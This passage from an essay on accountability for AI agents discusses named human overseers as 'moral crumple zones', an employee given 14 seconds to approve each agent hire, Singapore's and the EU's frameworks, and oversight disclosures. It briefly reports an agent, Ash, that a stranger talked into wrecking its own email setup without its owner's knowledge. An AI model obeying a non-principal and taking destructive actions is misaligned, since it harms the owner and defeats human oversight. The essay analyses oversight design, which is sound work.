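Many proposals also require a named human to be accountable for each agent. Under Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, organizations that use agents should keep people meaningfully accountable for them. The framework is guidance rather than law, and Srinivasan describes it as the first government framework specifically about agentic AI.

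The named person may take the blame without having had any control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash. Suppose X assigns one employee to approve every agent that its assistants hire, and they hire 2,000 a day. In an eight-hour shift, the employee has about 14 seconds for each. She could not discover in that time that a heating agent and a ventilation agent would together freeze a pipe, but her approval would be in the log. Requiring better logs could therefore make her position worse, because they would record her decision more clearly than X's decision to give her 14 seconds.

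The EU's code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models partly addresses this problem. According to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer that signs up must define who oversees, owns, monitors and checks its risks, and give those people suitable staff, money, information and computing power. The code covers developers' management of large-scale risks, but the same principle would suit companies that run agents. If X gave its employee neither the time to review a hire nor the power to refuse one, a court or regulator should treat her approval as evidence against X.

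Owners can be in a similar position. A stranger talked Ash into wrecking its own email setup, and Ash's owner found out only afterward and had to reinstall it himself. He had given Ash broad powers, so he was not a pure bystander, but he had no chance to intervene at the time. Shapira and her colleagues recommend that the people who build and deploy agents state what human oversight exists, what it can realistically achieve and which failures it will miss. X could then hardly claim that a person had been in control of Nora's cottage if its own statement showed that the person's job was to click "approve" every 14 seconds.
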